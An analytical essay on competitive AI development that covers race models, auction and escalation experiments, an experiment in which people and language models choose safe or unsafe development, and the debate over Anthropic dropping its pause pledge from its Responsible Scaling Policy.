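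A developer may worry that rivals won't believe a promise to slow down, and that a single rival ignoring it could keep the race going. The worry is reasonable, but it is still a forecast. Anthropic's policy says that a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections "has not yet arisen", although Anthropic considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The claim to be safer than others is harder to assess, because so many developers make it. Tan points out that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified moving fast by claiming they would be better stewards of the technology than their rivals, and they can't all be right. Each company knows far more about its own precautions than about anyone else's, and Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows that a company can be wrong even about its own precautions.

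Still, developers differ in what they test and publish, and one of them may really be more careful. The argument works if that developer is safer than whoever would gain from its absence, even if it isn't the safest in the industry. But if Anthropic paused, many of its customers might move to OpenAI, which has a comparable framework, rather than to the least careful developer available. The loss of safety would then be smaller than the phrase "weakest protections" suggests.

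Amodei describes how a leading company can improve safety at other companies. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Other companies can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

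But Amodei acknowledges that a company that isn't leading also has some of this influence, so leading only adds to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing means putting speed ahead of reducing risk. It also argues that a technical solution to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would not be enough, because there are several independent catastrophic risks. For example, people could still misuse an aligned system.

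Amodei replies that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. The four-month delay of Mythos is an example. A lead gives a developer time to be careful only if it is willing to let its rivals get closer.

The claim that a developer's progress does not speed up its rivals is the weakest of the four premises, and Amodei does not defend it. He writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals can copy a leader's methods, train on its models' outputs and point to its success when raising money. A defender of the argument can still say that other American developers are only months behind and would soon have made the same advances. On that view, the leader does speed up its rivals, but the gain in safety outweighs this.

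This weaker claim is more plausible, but it requires a comparison that nobody has made convincingly. Suppose again that B alone would carry a 9% risk. If A's influence removes 3 percentage points, while A's own models and the extra haste add 4, the total is 10%. A's marginal risk is then positive, even though A has made B safer.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That position does not follow from the argument about less careful rivals, who would still build unsafe AI if Anthropic stopped. He seems to accept that a developer should stop once the total risk is high enough, even if its rivals continue.

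### Races in which developers choose how careful to be

The example above uses fixed probabilities, and Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" when developers' choices affect the danger. In several formal models that include this effect, competitors choose how much care to take. They often choose too little because taking more care lowers their chance of winning.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where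 e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

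s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead is therefore Δ/e. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.6. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that enmity between firms might be low because the advantage of being first may be small, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they all depend on.

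In the model, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own, and to 42% if each knows both. Without this knowledge, a team can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut only adds risk. But a leader that knows its rival is close can tell that it will lose unless it cuts safety.

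Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, since states may discover that they are far apart or close. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder. Their finding that complete ignorance is safest is therefore a poor argument for keeping developers' test results secret.

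*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race. In the model, making the technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states become willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back.

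In one numerical example, two states in a race have fairly low enmity, and deploying the better-understood version of their AI carries a 5% risk of disaster. Their behaviour depends on the risk from the most powerful version. If it is below about 17%, both states deploy that version throughout the race. If it is between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the better-understood version. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, because the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions and could not respond by taking more risk.

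Frontier safety frameworks could have the same problem if they allow a release once a safeguard meets a set standard. The safeguard makes each release safer, but it may also lead to releases that would not have happened without it. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a concern when enmity between rivals is high, because they would probably deploy even without the safeguard.

They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is somewhat behind and badly wants to avoid losing may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand well. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely. If it is too far behind to have a real chance, or doesn't mind losing very much, it waits. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful when capabilities are public. Whether the race becomes safer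 when a lagging developer catches up therefore depends on how reckless that developer already is.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models a race in which each player decides how far to loosen its restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but past some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. Polborn assumes that the danger depends only on the least careful player, so a player with stricter restrictions than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same restrictions, and the player most eager to win determines how strict those can be.

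This supports Anthropic's claim that the least careful developers would set the pace, but it also weakens the case for staying in the race. If careful developers have to match the least careful one, their presence at the frontier doesn't make the technology any safer. Anthropic's argument works only if the company can compete without lowering its standards to its rivals' level, or can get its rivals to raise theirs.

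Polborn gives an example in which winning is worth only a tenth as much as a catastrophe would cost. A parameter, α, measures how much looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. Even in the safest equilibrium, his formula gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions matter moderately (α = 3) | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Restrictions matter greatly (α = 30) | 42% | 32% |

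A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Risk-taking is worst with two competitors. With more, relaxing the rules slightly is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe would harm each developer just as much.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, the sole drawback of restrictions is a lower chance of winning, and the danger depends only on the least careful player. The newer model is more realistic in one respect, because real developers have to pay for safety work, but it is too early to conclude that fewer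 competitors are always safer.

In the newer model, each firm also expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they still race. Adding a competitor to the worked example shows how this might happen. Suppose L is 300 and a third developer adds another 2 percentage points of risk. With two developers, each expects to gain 6. With three, each has a one-third chance of winning and the total risk is 10%, so each expects to lose about 17. But a developer that dropped out would lose 24, because the other two would carry on, so all three continue.

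Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's authors, gives the same explanation in a UChicago Harris article (2026). She says firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they join the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The effect of giving firms more money also changes at the critical size. More money always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Once the market passes the critical size, more money increases the risk. The more than $100 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 could therefore have made the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the AI industry has passed that size.

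## What people and AI models do in experimental races

The models described so far assume that players work out what is best for them and do it. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets the prize and the costs, and can calculate what a player would have earned by stopping. A player who keeps paying may be making a mistake, choosing the best response to rivals' actions, or reacting to having fallen behind.

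### Overspending before any money is sunk

In *All-pay auctions* (2006), Gneezy and Smorodinsky ran the simplest version of the all-pay auction with 120 economics undergraduates, in groups of four, eight or twelve. Each group played ten rounds. Each round, the students wrote down bids for a prize of 100 points (about $1.35), an assistant read out all the bids, and everyone paid what they had bid. In equilibrium, the bids in a round add up to 100 on average, and their total exceeds 100 about half the time. The students' total exceeded 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds. By the end, 102 students had lost money, 14 had broken even and four had made a profit of at most 19 points.

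A student who bid nothing in all ten rounds would have done at least as well as 116 of the 120, so most of them were not playing a best response to the others. They seldom paid more than the prize's value of 100, which the winning bid exceeded in only eight rounds. They lost money because several of them bid high for a prize that only one could win.

A sunk-cost error cannot explain the first round, when nobody had spent anything yet and groups of twelve still bid an average total of 490 points. In later rounds the students had losses to recover, but their total bids fell, reaching 240 points by the tenth round in groups of twelve and dropping from 250 to 205 in groups of four. Much of the fall in the largest groups came from students who stopped bidding. In a typical group of twelve, more than seven members bid in the first round. By the last round, only three to five people were bidding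 on average, whatever the size of the group, but together they still bid more than twice the value of the prize.

A survey of contest experiments by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta found overbidding in most all-pay experiments in which everyone knew the value of the prize. But in rank-order tournaments, average effort is close to what theory predicts (Sheremeta 2013). Luck helps decide who wins a tournament, so someone who tries slightly less hard than a rival can still win. Luck matters in AI research too, which may make the race less wasteful than the all-pay results suggest.

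One possible cause of overbidding is regret. Bidders who narrowly lose and then learn the winning bid may wish they had bid more, and so bid higher next time. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* examines this by varying what bidders learn after each auction. It also cites evidence that when bidders value the prize differently and know only their own valuation, those with high valuations are the only ones who tend to overbid. If developers behave the same way, the worst overspending would come from those who expect the most from AI.

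### Bidding past the value of the prize

In *Too Much Invested to Quit*, Teger (1980) ran Shubik's dollar auction in the laboratory and asked bidders why they kept going. Early on they mostly said they wanted to make money, but as the bids rose they talked more about recovering losses, beating the other bidder and not looking foolish. However, people can't always explain their own behaviour well, and a wish to recover losses is hard to distinguish from a sensible bet that the rival is about to quit. Brockner (1981) ran further experiments on face-saving, which could keep people bidding even when another raise makes no financial sense.

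*Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, by Hafenbrädl and Woike, reports three dollar-auction experiments with 1,229 participants in total. Most people, including experienced managers, bid more than the prize was worth, for example more than €10 for a €10 prize. The design ruled out two reasons a real company might bid high: to build a reputation for toughness or to weaken a rival for a later contest. Even so, a bid above €10 does not prove that the bidder made a mistake, as the example of Ann and Ben showed.

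The results on learning are better evidence that people escalate by mistake. People who had already played the auction, or a game with the same structure, escalated less the next time, and so did people who had only learned what happened to others. Bidders who understood the game from the start would have had little reason to change. But experience may also have taught them that rivals rarely quit, which would make stopping the right choice even for someone who had made no mistake before.

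Setting a personal limit before the auction did not reduce escalation, although it does in projects with no rival. Hafenbrädl and Woike suggest that calm people cannot foresee how they will feel in the middle of a contest. A safety threshold is the same kind of limit, although a company at least has written procedures and outside critics, which these bidders did not.

In one extreme case, the management scholar Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill to a class of about 70 executives, and the bidding reached $2,000. Murnighan had increased the bidding step from $1 to $50 during the auction. With $50 steps, the bidder in second place has to add $100 to take the lead, which is more than the $20 prize is worth even if the rival is certain to quit. However, some of the executives may not have been bidding seriously, because they may have guessed that Murnighan would not make them pay the full amount,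 as turned out to be the case.

### Sunk-cost error or a good reason to continue

In the equilibrium of the dollar auction, a bidder is as likely to stop after losing a lot as after losing a little. Bidders who make the sunk-cost error should become less likely to stop as their losses grow. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* tests this on auctions in which every bid costs a fee and the last bidder gets to buy the item. If bidders followed the equilibrium, a bid with a 75-cent fee would return 75 cents on average at every stage. Late in these auctions, bids returned only 18 to 24 cents, which means the auctions ended about a quarter to a third as often as they would have to for a bid to break even.

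This is probably the clearest evidence here of a sunk-cost error, because the return gets worse as bidders spend more. But people who are still bidding late in an auction may be unusual, perhaps more stubborn or fonder of the contest. The paper tries to allow for this by comparing auctions with similar items and conditions but different amounts already spent.

Psychologists have mostly studied escalation in projects without a rival. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played an executive dividing research money between two company divisions. Some chose a division to support and then learned that it had done badly. In the next round of funding, they gave it more money than students who had read that another executive made the original choice. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people keep spending to avoid admitting they were wrong.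 Both groups had the same facts about the division, so its prospects alone cannot explain the difference. But students who picked the division themselves may have thought more highly of it from the start.

Glen Whyte proposed in 1986 that people keep spending because they take more risks when facing a loss, whether or not they caused it. That same year, Mark Davis and Philip Bobko found that personal responsibility made no difference when they described the situation to participants in positive terms, which fits Whyte's account better than Staw's. Later research supports the pattern itself. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found more escalation when people had spent more, when they were responsible for the original decision, and when the project was closer to completion.

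Many sunk-cost experiments don't separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion. A project that has used 90% of its budget is usually also about 90% finished, so finishing it costs only another 10%. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately, completion had the larger effect. According to Boehne (2002), their work suggests that the usual psychological explanations may be irrelevant to several well-known experiments. Finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible, whatever it has cost so far. A developer with a trained model is in much the same position, so its decision to release the model is poor evidence of a sunk-cost error.

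### A laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in charge of rival technology companies. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. They earned 2 points each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

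Only the winner, or players who tied, faced a risk from choosing Unsafe. At the end, a setback could wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

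The table gives a player's expected points when each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other. But players could change course during the race, which made it harder to keep both sides Safe. At 90%, someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who was always Safe would win by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback, and would expect about 99 points. When Fernández Domingos and Han include strategies that copy a rival's last move, always choosing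 Safe is never an equilibrium. A player should open with Unsafe at 10% and 60%, and at 90% should open with Safe and then copy the rival.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, did not predict how they played.

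The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small increase that was barely statistically significant. Judged by the payoffs, people were too cautious at 10% and too reckless at 90%, so they seem to have responded only weakly to the size of the risk.

### How much the unplanned findings can bear

The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not commit to testing in advance. Researchers who run enough tests will find some patterns by chance. With twenty independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one test will pass the usual 5% standard is 64%.

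A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002), so a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have been 50% likely to choose Unsafe was about 65% likely to do so after the rival chose Unsafe. The result would remain significant even after a strict correction for twenty tests. People also tend to copy their rivals in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes the finding more believable.

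But the effect was smaller in the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which allows some pairs to be generally more Unsafe than others. The coefficient was 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise the same player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to only about 57%. Part of the larger estimate may come from pairs in which both players had settled into racing, so that each player's moves predicted the other's even though neither was reacting to the last round. The researchers warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

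The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe play, has weaker support. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without adjusting for players' first moves, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). It also seems to have depended on the previous round's moves. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimates imply that the player was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could test the effect of position properly.

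The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. People might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival because those rounds paid more.

The risk was also private, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and losing the race removed the danger. When a catastrophe would be shared, a developer that falls behind is still exposed to the winner's mistakes. This experiment cannot show whether shared risk would make people more careful, because their choices could hurt someone else, or less careful, because a rival would endanger them anyway.

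### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Five were smaller, cheaper models (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models). The other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. The next table breaks down the available results by maximum risk and includes an evolutionary model of the game, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The figures for people leave out the first round.

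| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, but almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. It responded to the risk far more sharply than people did. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people on average, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was one of the worst predictors of the model's choices.

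Pham and colleagues compared the opening rounds of 760 players, human and AI, and found eleven common patterns that covered all but 98 of them. People showed all eleven, whereas every Opus 5 player fell into one of just two. The paper's title reflects this contrast, but the comparison is a little unfair to the models, because sixty players running on one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty different people. Together, the seven models showed a wide range of behaviour.

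Instructions strongly affected the models' behaviour. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Among the models tested this way, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. If a company asked a model whether to release a product, the answer could depend heavily on how the company had described itself.

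It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and may understand the game much better. GPT-5-nano's safe play might have come from weighing the risk, or just from a bias toward an option called "Safe".

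In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These results do not show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, partly because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

The prizes in these experiments were worth a few dollars, and the players decided alone and within minutes. An AI developer has months to decide, professional advisers and far more to lose, which should reduce simple mistakes. But managers also escalated in the dollar auctions, so business experience alone does not prevent escalation. Experience of the particular game did help, but AI developers can get little of it. The students in the all-pay auctions saw the result of each round immediately, whereas a developer that orders a data centre may not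 know for years whether it was a good investment.

Staw's result suggests that someone who did not approve the original spending would find it easier to stop. An independent board could play this role, but groups do not always correct their members' mistakes. A close-knit board may defend a failing plan for longer than any member would alone, though a divided board may question it early.

Escalation of commitment also requires a failing course of action. Staw's students had learned that their division was doing badly, while AI developers have mostly seen their revenue grow. If demand fell sharply and developers kept expanding because of what they had already spent, the sunk-cost error would be easier to recognise. To detect one now, an outsider would have to compare developers with similar prospects and remaining costs but different past spending, but there are too few frontier developers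 to do this convincingly.

The all-pay results and the tendency to copy a rival are more relevant to the present race because neither depends on a sunk-cost error. The students overspent before they had anything to recover, and players in the AI race experiment became more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. Developers may likewise spend too much or cut safety work even if past spending doesn't affect their decisions.

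## Whether public commitments hold under competition

A developer that expects competition to push it past a safety threshold can try to bind itself in advance. Many people took Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy as an attempt to do this. Such a promise holds only if breaking it would harm the developer more than continuing would benefit it, and in a close race that benefit can be large.

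### Commitments and stated intentions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people gain by binding themselves. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain at any price below $20,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the paperwork. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

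A *commitment* is a step that makes a later choice hard or impossible to reverse, such as betting money on following through with a plan. Announcing the plan only states a current intention. A company's promise to pause if its models become too dangerous could be either, depending on what happens to the company if it doesn't pause.

A promise changes behaviour only if other people can see when it is broken, the promiser would lose more than they gain by breaking it, and they can't easily change its terms. The buyer's bet would be worthless if the price were secret, the forfeit were $50, or the third party would cancel the bet on request.

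### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier race between A and B, a catastrophe costs each developer 500, winning is worth 100, and finishing costs another 20. The risk of catastrophe is 8% if both continue and 6% if only one does. Each developer's expected payoff is 50 − 20 − 40 = −10 if both continue and 0 if both stop. If only one continues, its expected payoff is 50 and the other's is −30. Suppose A has promised to stop and suffers a penalty P if it continues.

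- If B continues, A gets −10 − P by continuing and −30 by stopping. The promise holds if P is more than 20.
- If B stops, A gets 50 − P by continuing and 0 by stopping. The promise holds only if P is more than 50.

A needs a larger penalty when B has stopped because it could then have the whole prize to itself.

If both developers have promised to stop and the penalty for breaking the promise is 30, each prefers to continue only if the other stops. One of them may then continue alone. In that case, the risk of catastrophe falls from 8% to 6%, but the developer that keeps its promise has a payoff of −30, while the one that breaks it has a payoff of 20 even after the penalty.

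A developer also loses by binding itself alone. If A faces a penalty of 30 for continuing and B faces none, A stops and B continues. A then gets −30 instead of −10, and B gets 50 instead of −10. A company that cared only about its own payoff would refuse to make such a promise, so voluntary promises are likely to carry small penalties for breaking them or to include exceptions that depend on what rivals do.

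Weak monitoring raises the penalty required. If only half of all breaches are discovered, the penalty for a discovered breach has to exceed 40 when the rival continues and 100 when it stops. A penalty of 120 would deter A in both cases, because A would expect to lose 60 by breaking its promise. But if A can instead publish a weaker policy and lose only 15 from bad publicity, it will do that and continue, since it gains more than 15 by continuing in either case.

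### Where a penalty could come from

Suppose a reputation for being trustworthy is worth 4 units to a developer per generation of models, because it makes hiring and dealing with governments easier. If breaking a commitment gains the developer 20 units, the loss of trust would have to last more than five generations to outweigh the gain. A developer that expects to win the race within two generations has less to fear from losing trust.

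Anthropic's experience suggests that the commercial cost of dropping a safety commitment can be modest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. Yet nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, its valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Eadicicco. Nobody can tell what the company would have been worth if it had kept the pledge.

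*Staff.* Good researchers are scarce, so losing them could be a serious penalty for continuing. In the example, if B continues, A would stop only if losing staff cut its chance of winning from 50% to below 30%. At 30%, A gets 30 − 20 − 40 = −30 by continuing, the same as by stopping. Employees can also reveal breaches. Under its current policy, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of violations, and does not let non-disparagement agreements prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public. But employees who own shares also benefit if their company wins, and some employees will agree with a decision to continue.

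Customers mostly pay for what a model can do, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. Customers are therefore more likely to punish a developer for delaying a model than for breaking a safety promise. They might leave after a failure that harmed them, but this would not penalise a broken promise that caused no harm.

A frontier safety framework is not a contract, and developers have separated their voluntary promises from their legal duties. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal duties. Regulators can enforce what the law requires, but that excludes most of the more ambitious promises. Shareholders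 could sue a listed company for misleading them, but such a suit would be hard to win if the company had openly described its safety plans as changeable.

None of these penalties seems likely to reach half the value of winning. Together they might reach a fifth, especially if many researchers left at once, but a developer could avoid most of them by changing its policy openly and explaining why.

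### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the corresponding safety requirements (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). According to Williams and Freund, the policy allowed an exception based on rivals' actions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped.

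The October 2024 version kept the pledge but widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. In the worked example, this exception frees A from the pledge whenever B continues without safeguards.

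In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a related promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally come in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Seven weeks later, it activated its ASL-3 protections. Under the old promise, reaching that level would have required it to have ASL-4 tests ready.

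Version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made for a weak case when asking others to act. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
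- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND has described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible", and probably achievable only with help from national security agencies.

In the policy, Anthropic emphasises a *collective action problem*, in which each developer does badly by acting alone even though all would gain by acting together. This is its argument about less careful rivals, but it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

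The timing is hard to explain by competition alone, because the 2024 exception already covered the situation Anthropic feared. Anthropic could have kept the pledge until a rival's behaviour triggered the exception. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but argues that safety teams needed to know whether to aim for protections they could realistically build or ones nobody could finish in time. He saw no plausible way to meet the higher standards within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or taking a step almost as drastic, such as offering models only in very limited settings.

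The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund add that relying on the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Both problems arise with any threshold that has serious consequences, and Anthropic could have reduced them by letting someone outside the company decide whether it had crossed one.

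### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics rely heavily on what Anthropic's employees said about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Some told him that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear, and called them "very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

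People may have made important decisions because of these assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, but thinks the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI mattered more. He disputes the accusation about regulation because the company hoped its voluntary rules would become a model for laws.

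Thomas also concedes that the early policy and many employees' statements "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He considers this poor judgement, including on his own part. He says staff had access to discussions of something like the new policy as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions with the firmer commitment, in March and May, without telling the public that it might drop the commitment.

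Mowshowitz and Habryka argue that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences, even if keeping it would have been a mistake. Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, but he thinks it should now describe itself as "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He has promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period despite significant harm to itself.

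Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies that the company made "any kind of U-turn". He argues that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead", and would probably have made Anthropic irrelevant. He says the company remains committed to matching or exceeding its competitors' efforts on catastrophic risk if they are all transparently doing the right thing.

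Karnofsky's defence, by contrast, is that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a main goal when he helped develop policies of this kind in 2023. He says he wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give lawmakers practices that companies had already tested. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and thinks rigid rules can force companies into expensive measures that do little for safety. Habryka and Thomas say Karnofsky, at least, has been consistent about this.

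The two sides disagree more about what counts as a promise than about the facts. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, and it made the change openly, before it had a model that would have required it to either pause or break its word. But it let people believe it had made a stronger commitment and, as Williams and Freund point out, failed to correct them. Those who relied on that belief have good reason to say that Anthropic broke a promise. In Schelling's terms, the pledge was an intention backed by the company's reputation, and rewriting it harmed Anthropic less than a pause of months or years would have.

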